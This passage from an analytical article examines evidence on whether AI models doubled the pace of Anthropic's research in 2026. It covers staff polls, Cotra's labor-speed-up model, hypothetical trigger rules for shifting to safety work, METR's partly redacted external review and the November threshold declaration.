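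The change over time may be more useful to a developer than the level. The October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If employees overrate their output by a constant factor, that factor cancels when one figure is divided by the other, and the doubling is real. But nobody knows whether the bias stayed constant or whether the same people voted, and enthusiasm for a new model could account for some of the rise.

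The polls' readings are far above two, but employees would probably report a large gain whether overall progress had doubled or risen by only a third. The polls' likelihood ratio is therefore close to one.

### From doubled progress to a larger gain in labor

Cotra argues that a labor gain as large as 12 may nevertheless be about right. The argument starts from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve at more than double their old rate for overall progress to double, because all the extra progress has to come from them.

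Algorithms come from two inputs, researchers' labor and the compute they use for experiments. If AI increases only the labor, labor has to rise even more to make up for experiment compute that hasn't sped up. In symbols, let *g* be the overall rate of progress relative to the old one, *c* the share of the old progress that came from training compute, and α the importance of labor relative to experiment compute, between 0 and 1. The improvement in algorithms *m* and the labor speed-up *u* are then

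$$m = 1+\frac{g-1}{1-c}\qquad\qquad u = m^{1/\alpha}$$

Cotra puts *m* at about 2.5 to 3 for a doubling, which corresponds to training compute having supplied a third to a half of earlier progress. In the example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so each supplies half of the progress and *m* is 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, α is one half and the labor speed-up is *m*², which is between 4 and 9.

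The last step is to account for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. The human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply ever more labor to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, the speed-up needed today is about 10, and notes that this is close to the staff's 12. A speed-up of 10 means that every researcher does ten days of work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

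The result depends strongly on the assumptions. The next table gives the labor speed-up before the allowance for diminishing returns, with training compute supplying half of earlier progress:

| Overall rate of progress | Labor matters more (α = 0.7) | Equal (α = 0.5) | Experiment compute matters more (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 times | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 times | 10 | 25 | 214 |

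In every cell, the labor speed-up is larger than the acceleration in overall progress, so that part of Cotra's argument seems well supported under this kind of model. The figure of 10 is much less certain. If AI accounts for only 80 percent of the extra algorithmic progress, its labor speed-up in the middle cell falls from 9 to 4.6. Under Kwa's simpler conversion, which raises researchers' output to the power 0.55, a speed-up of only 3.5 is enough to double overall progress. The match with the staff polls is weak support because a different reasonable choice of α would have matched a very different poll result.

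A developer that wants to act when overall progress doubles therefore shouldn't set a twofold threshold on an indicator of labor or individual output. Even if the March poll's fourfold gain had been accurate, it would have been at the bottom of Cotra's range for a doubling of overall progress.

### When each rule would have fired

We can use these readings to ask, in hindsight, when different rules would have been triggered. The thresholds and error rates are invented for this exercise, and neither Anthropic nor METR used these rules.

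| When the reading applied | Indicator | Reading | At least twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Individual output, staff poll | 4 times | Yes |
| April to June | Merged code per engineer | 8 times | Yes |
| August | Leading indicator in the private risk report | 1.97 times | Just short |
| August | Share of AI research work that Claude leads | 26% | Different scale |
| Late September | Speed-up in the Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times | Unclear |
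| October | Individual output, Slack polls | 12 times | Yes |
| October | Growth of the AECI | 1.9 times | Just short |
| October | METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | Borderline |

A developer might choose three of these indicators and set a loose and a strict threshold for each. These could be 2 times and 9 times (the top of Cotra's range) for staff polls, 25 and 50 percent for the share of work that Claude leads, and 1.5 times and 2 times for the estimated speed-up in model progress.

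| Rule | Loose thresholds | Strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | March | October |
| Two-of-three | By August | Not by November 10 |
| All-of | Late September | Not by November 10 |

These dates assume an observer inside the company who saw each result as soon as it existed. The public learned of the August share only in September. If the private 1.97 counts as a measure of model progress, the all-of rule with loose thresholds would also have fired in August.

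The thresholds affected the date at least as much as the choice of rule. With loose thresholds, the first and last rules fired about half a year apart. Strict thresholds delayed the any-of rule by seven months and kept the other two from firing before Anthropic's declaration. The strict two-of-three rule nearly fired, since the October polls had crossed their threshold and the AECI was at 1.9, just below its threshold of 2. The strict all-of rule was much further from firing because it also required Claude to lead 50 percent of the work.

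For the Bayesian rule, suppose that a March poll this high has a 90 percent chance of appearing if progress has doubled and a 75 percent chance if it hasn't, a ratio of 1.2. Give the share of work that Claude leads a ratio of 1.5 and the AECI the cautious 2.3 calculated above. The October polls add nothing, because they probably repeat the errors of the March one. The probability that progress has doubled is then:

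| After | Prior of 20% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| March poll | 23% | 6% |
| August share of work | 31% | 9% |
| October AECI | 51% | 18% |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer acts once its probability exceeds 25 percent. This happens in August with the higher prior but never with the lower one. The lower prior fairly describes what many specialists believed at the start of the year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said this was seriously wrong. If a developer with the same low prior considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it acts above 10 percent, a level it reaches in October.

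A developer with Anthropic's private information could make a simpler calculation. Anthropic's central estimate in August was just below two, and it called a figure above two "plausible". If "plausible" meant a probability of one in three, that would have triggered the 25 percent rule in August, three months before the declaration. The public sentence "not yet by a factor of 2" described the most likely value, but a decision about safety research requires the probability that the value is above the threshold.

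These dates can't establish which rule was right, because nobody knows when, or whether, Anthropic's models reached the level at which research should shift toward safety. A doubling is only Anthropic's proxy for that level. It is also easy to choose thresholds in hindsight that give a sensible date. If the loose threshold for Claude's share of the work had been 30 percent instead of 25, the two-of-three rule would have fired in late September instead of August.

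### The July models and the November declaration

METR's second report of November 5 reviewed the August risk report's conclusions about automated research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible, since an early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the danger is high.

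If July 15 was the right date, the declaration came almost four months late. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles in about that time. The delay probably did less harm than that suggests, because Anthropic had started much of its planned security work and red-teaming without waiting for the threshold. The same delay would have been more serious for a developer that began safety work only after such a declaration.

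Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the filing of November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected next and the pace of progress, and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress and its position against the policy, along with new steps on safety and security. The report would be most useful if it gave a probability for each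 part of the threshold and the evidence for it, because neither the filing nor METR's public report provides these.

### Redactions and a single source of data

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

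McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but not against showing the details to a public body that can keep them confidential. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

The redactions leave outsiders with one indicator, METR's verdict, in place of a large body of evidence. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, so outsiders should give the verdict more weight than the AECI trend. But they shouldn't multiply the two as if they were independent, because METR used the trend to reach its verdict.

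All the company's indicators also rely on data from Anthropic, which supplied the scores, surveys, code counts and compute figures, while METR controlled the methods and conclusions. An error in how Anthropic records its internal models, for instance, would affect both the AECI trend and METR's judgment of it. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. Rapid progress appeals to investors when the company is about to sell shares, but crossing the threshold brings new duties and closer scrutiny.

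METR acknowledges that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also discloses that one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures make the verdict more credible, but METR would still have to negotiate access again to repeat the investigation.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. If Anthropic raises the share going to safety now that the threshold has been met, outsiders will have to rely on the company's own account.
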